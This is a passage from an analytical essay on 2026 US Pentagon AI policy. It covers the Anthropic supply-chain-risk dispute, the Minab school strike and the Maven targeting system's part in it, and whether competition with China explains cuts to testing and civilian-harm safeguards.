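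Some of the delay would be easy to avoid. Courtney gives the example of an AI maintenance tool that the Air Force has certified for aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start from the beginning and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Ships and aircraft differ enough that the Navy would need some tests of its own, but a common standard of evidence would save months at little risk. A list of the board's waivers would show whether it has mostly been removing duplication like this, which would make the safety critique wrong, or excusing targeting systems from realistic tests, which would make the critique right.

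### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks. The company insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February 2026 Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems.

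In August a federal judge permanently blocked the designation, ruling it illegal and without basis (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*), but the ruling did not bring Anthropic's business back. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir supplies the system in which the military used Claude, so Sankar was in a position to know, but he also had a commercial reason to say that the change went smoothly.

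Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was a safeguard, although it came from a supplier and the Pentagon had its own directive on the subject. The race framing only partly explains the dispute, by showing why Hegseth wanted commercial models quickly and with few conditions. But the designation worked against speed, because the Pentagon was forcing out a leading model that its planners were already using. Someone who cared only about staying ahead of China would probably have accepted two limits on uses that the military did not yet need. A disagreement about whether a company may tell the government what to do fits the facts better.

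The loss of Anthropic's limits has caused no known harm. Those limits would probably not have prevented the worst incident of the year, because that strike does not appear to have involved a fully autonomous weapon.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to a CNN story that Egypt Independent reprinted.

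The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so nearly everything known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The most detailed account is Bloomberg's September investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes it for a newsletter that openly opposes the administration, but other outlets have reported most of the same points.

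The error began with American databases that still listed the school's site as military. The school stood beside a naval base, on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Builders appear to have finished walling it off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

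Several later checks might have caught the mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings included alerts in the Pentagon's software for preparing targets.

The staff who worked on preventing civilian harm were another check. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon had cut them by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, on Hegseth's orders. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. This is the clearest example of a removed safeguard in the record, though a larger team might not have reviewed this target among so many.

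### How much AI contributed

American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's descendant of the Pentagon's Project Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to draw up and check target lists from hours to minutes.

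Critics sometimes cite Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times repeated Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. These results are poor, but they don't explain Minab, where the mistake was in a record that people had failed to update. As far as anyone has reported, Maven did not mistake a picture of a school for a picture of a barracks.

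AI also seems to have contributed by letting planners prepare many more targets than they had time to examine, and by giving some of them false confidence. Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If that describes the product accurately, commanders were relying on a check that did not exist. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition does not prove that Palantir's software caused the accident, but it suggests that such a check was feasible. If officers had tested Maven with deliberately outdated records before the war, they would have learned that they could not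 count on it to catch such errors.

A person probably made the final decision in the Minab strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has very little time to make it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets had become "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

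Militaries have also killed many civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies existing military procedures can make such errors happen faster. The fairest reading of what is known about Minab seems to be that the faulty record came first and the speed of the campaign left fewer chances to notice it.

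### The unpublished findings

Officials said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault for the Iran school strike. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and in May its commander told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By July lawmakers were demanding the results, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Other officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

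Some headlines have overstated the evidence, such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The officials behind the story also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

Some legal findings about the strike don't depend on AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. A UN mission later reported grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

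These accounts mention China only once. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles and to other priorities such as China and North Korea. If that helps explain why nobody updated the record, the Minab strike supports Andrew Latham's warning about planning around one rival. But that problem comes from having a pacing threat, and it would exist even if neither the United States nor China had any AI.

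### What the race framing can explain

The timing also makes it hard to blame the Minab strike on Hegseth's AI memorandum. He signed it only seven weeks before the strike, when Maven was already in use and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff. The memorandum may still have encouraged officers to trust new tools.

Causes other than competition with China explain more. The pace of strikes in Iran came from an order for an extensive opening assault, and commanders at war have good reason to hit an enemy's missiles before it can fire them, whatever China is doing. Hegseth had complained for years before taking office that lawyers and rules of engagement held American troops back. That view explains his cuts to civilian protection at least as well as an arms race does.

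A third cause is impatience with procurement, which is often justified. GAO has criticized both the cuts to the testing office and the Pentagon's slow, rigid weapons testing. An official can reasonably want to change that system, but it is hard to see how removing most of the independent testers would make testing faster.

The influence of industry is harder to judge. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired many former officials and greatly increased its lobbying budget. This may help explain why the Pentagon bought so much from the company, but it doesn't show that Palantir wanted weaker safeguards. In August, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether defense companies had helped decide which programs to drop from the testing office's list, which suggests that the lawmakers did not know. Suppliers have also taken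 different positions. Anthropic fought to keep its limits, and by November Palantir was emphasizing civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

The timing also suggests that talk of a race with China isn't enough to weaken safety. The Pentagon added most of its AI safeguards between 2020 and 2023, when its leaders were openly naming China as the main threat. It made its deepest cuts in 2025, and by the end of that year it was softening its public language about China. Two short periods can't prove much, but the change of administration is a better explanation for the cuts.

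One can attribute a narrower but still serious change to the race framing. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth deliberately lowered the standard for AI and gave competition as the reason. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has been hurt as a result, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say how far officials have acted on the memorandum.

The arms-race framing may also matter indirectly, by making lost safeguards harder to restore. An officer who wants to restore the civilian-harm team to ten people, or to spend an extra month testing a targeting tool, now has to argue for it in a department where Hegseth has declared that "speed wins". Feldstein saw similar thinking in the Iran war, where he thought leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. People can think this way without worrying about China, but warnings about China have made the belief more respectable.
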